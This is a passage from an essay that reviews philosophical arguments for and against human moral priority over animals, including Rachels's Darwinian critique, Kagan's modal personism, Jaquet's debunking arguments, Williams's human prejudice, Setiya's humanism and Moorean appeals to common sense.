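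One of her examples is episodic memory, memory of particular events in one's own life. Scrub-jays hide food and may remember doing so. The psychologist David Premack suggests that human memory is superior because it works for every kind of event, while the bird's may work only for hidden food. Figdor replies that this ranks memories, not the moral worth of those who have them. Drawing a moral conclusion from it relies on the *scala naturae*, the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans on the top rung, but evolution is a branching tree with no species at the top.

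Figdor is right that we can't derive a moral ranking from biology, but she also says that no evolved capacity can justify valuing one kind of life over another. The capacity to suffer evolved too, yet most critics of speciesism think it makes a pig's life matter in a way a cabbage's does not. They defend this with moral arguments, and a defender of human priority could try to do the same for self-awareness. Figdor's argument shows that the defender needs a moral premise, but not that every such premise is false.

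### What Rachels took from Darwin

In *Created from Animals* (1990), the philosopher James Rachels used evolution to argue against human priority in a different way. According to Rachels, the traditional belief in a special human dignity rested on two claims, that God made humans in his own image and that only humans are rational.

Rachels thinks evolution takes away our reasons for believing either claim, though he doesn't say it disproves them. Natural selection explains how living things came to be so well adapted without a designer, and if we are related to other animals, we should expect our minds to differ from theirs only in degree. Without those reasons, he argues, we should base our treatment of individuals on their own characteristics and not on the groups they belong to. We may treat a human and a chimpanzee differently when they differ in a relevant way. For example, a chimpanzee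 can't benefit from a university education, but this is no reason to ignore its pain.

Rachels uses scientific evidence to assess the reasons people give for believing in human dignity. He makes no claim about what causes the belief, so this is not a debunking argument. He therefore doesn't need experiments on meat-eaters or a principle about which processes lead to the truth, and his argument doesn't threaten to undermine the theory of evolution.

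Rachels criticizes the reasons people give for putting humans first, so he has less to say to people who give none. Richard Posner, who relied on intuition alone, could accept everything Rachels says about God and rationality without changing his mind. Debunking arguments are aimed at people like Posner. A critic could use Rachels's arguments against the traditional case for human priority and Jaquet's against the intuition that remains.

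Figdor thinks Rachels puts too much weight on similarity. Rachels asks how it can be right to treat humans and animals so differently if they are so much alike, which suggests that it might be right if they were less alike. In Figdor's view, even a human ability that differed in kind from anything in other animals would deserve only admiration. Rachels's emphasis on individuals partly protects him from this criticism, because he can ask whether a given difference, large or small, is relevant to the treatment in question.

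### Kagan's persons and the question of who is a speciesist

Kagan has explored another way to give nearly all humans a higher status. He defines a *modal person* as someone who is, or could have been, rational and self-aware. A man who has had a severe brain injury since birth is a modal person, because he would have been able to reason without the injury, but a pig is not. Kagan suggests, without fully committing himself, that modal persons count for more, a view he calls modal personism.

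Kagan also thinks that most people already believe something like it, and so are not speciesists. When kryptonite is killing Superman, nobody in the audience thinks his pain matters less because he isn't human. If Kagan is right about this, debunkers have been explaining a belief that few people hold.

Jaquet (2025) disputes this, citing results from Caviola and colleagues, who asked participants to choose between saving a human and saving an "Atlan", a member of an imaginary alien species with human-like minds. Only a third said they would toss a coin, and more than half would save the human. When the alternative was a newly discovered ape with similar mental abilities, 85 per cent would save the human. Loyalty may explain some of these choices, but the participants clearly took species into account.

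Jaquet also questions Kagan's definition, on which a speciesist must think that humans count for more than *all* non-humans. He imagines Barb, a white woman who looks down on black people but thinks Asians count for as much as white people. Barb is still a racist. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks humans count for more than pigs can be a speciesist even if they think Superman counts for as much as humans.

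Another philosopher, Travis Timmerman, argues that people would give up speciesism once they understood what follows from it. He describes a baby who, because of a huge mutation, belongs genetically to a new species. She looks like any other baby but will never be cleverer than a dog. Nobody would say she matters less than other babies. Jaquet agrees, but expects that speciesists would insist that she is human and that the biologists' definition is wrong.

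One of Jaquet's replies to Timmerman causes a problem for his own project. He describes Buck, who treats black people badly but has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is a racist without holding a racist theory, and Jaquet infers that people can be speciesists without believing that humans have a higher status. If so, evidence that most people favour humans is not yet evidence that most people hold the belief Jaquet wants to debunk. Some may favour humans only out of habit, and a debunking argument can't remove the justification for a belief they don't have. The argument becomes relevant once somebody challenges them and they start to defend what they do.

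Modal personism has consequences that few people would welcome, so it doesn't look like an excuse for what they do anyway. Jaquet imagines two women, Grace and Jane, with equally severe mental disabilities. Grace's comes from an accident in the womb and Jane's from her genes, so Grace could have been rational but Jane could not. Kagan reports an intuition that Jane's interests matter much less than Grace's, but none of the people Jaquet asked agreed.

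Jaquet also imagines a future in which gene therapy could make any fish rational, but people use it only on humans. Every fish could then have been rational, yet we would hardly start treating fish as our equals. It is hard to see why someone's pain should count for more because of what they might have been. Even if Kagan could explain this, he would have shown only that possible persons come first, which leaves out humans like Jane.

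### Taking the human side

Other philosophers think that being human matters in itself. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams thought that our values are human values, and that we may count the fact that someone is human as a reason to help them, without claiming that humans are important to the universe. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that things would go better without us. He thought we should ask any human tempted to agree with the aliens which side they were on.

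Jaquet answers that many shared memberships give us no special duties. We also belong to a race, to the mammals and to the animal kingdom, and few people think that white people should favour one another. He suggests that we owe more to friends and relatives because treating them as strangers would damage our relationships with them. Species membership wouldn't be damaged in this way, because you would be just as human if you cared as much about a pig's pain as about a person's.

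Williams could say that solidarity among humans is more like taking sides in a fight than like friendship. That fits his example, since the aliens want to get rid of us. But a good reason to defend ourselves against an attack doesn't justify discounting the pain of pigs and other creatures that pose no threat to us.

Kahane notes that debunking arguments have little force against Williams, because Williams rejects objective values. But he avoids them by defending a weaker claim than the human-priority belief. If he is right, humans have a reason to put humans first, just as the aliens might have a reason to put aliens first. It doesn't follow that human interests count for more from everyone's point of view.

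Kieran Setiya defends the stronger claim. His view, which he calls humanism, "insists on the equal and distinctive worth of human beings" compared with other animals. He relies on a non-biological idea of humanity to include people with severe disabilities from birth. He also claims that the most compelling objections to racism and sexism rest on humanism. If he is right, humanism would have independent support, because nearly everyone is sure that racism is wrong, and their certainty doesn't depend on how they feel about other animals.

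Figdor replies that racists have often used the same idea. They thought of their victims as less than human, with cruder minds, and so could agree that all true humans are equal. A simpler difficulty is that objecting to racism requires us to believe that all humans count equally, but not that animals count for less. The wrongness of racism therefore supports the "equal" in Setiya's definition but not the "distinctive". Unless he has another argument for the distinctive worth of humans, that part of his view still seems to rest on the same intuition.

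### The appeal to common sense

The philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas think that we can be confident of human priority without being able to say what justifies it. Jaquet sets out the argument they want to resist:

1. If human interests count for more than the like interests of animals, there must be a morally relevant difference between all humans and all animals.
2. There is no such difference.
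3. So human interests don't count for more.

Their response follows G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any philosophical argument that he couldn't know it. They say we are likewise surer that humans count for more than we are that both premises are true, so we should reject one of the premises, even if we don't know which.

Jaquet thinks this way of arguing can be perfectly reasonable, though critics often call it dogmatic. When a clever argument leads to an absurd conclusion, we are often right to suppose that it contains a mistake we haven't found. But he objects that the method works only if our confidence that the conclusion is false is justified. If tribalism and the discomfort of eating meat make people certain that humans count for more, they can't use that certainty to answer a critic of speciesism, just as they couldn't if a pill had made them certain.

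This defence rests only on people's confidence that humans come first, so discounting that intuition weakens it more than any of the others. Its supporters can fairly reply that the evidence about tribalism and meat-eating is incomplete, and that we should discount the intuition only in part. But even a partial discount may change the result. The case against human priority also relies on common sense, since Jaquet supports the second premise with beliefs such as that babies count as much as adults and women as much as men. Someone who was only slightly more confident of human priority than of the two premises would have to change sides after a small loss of confidence, but someone who found human priority overwhelmingly obvious could lose much more and still reasonably reject the argument.
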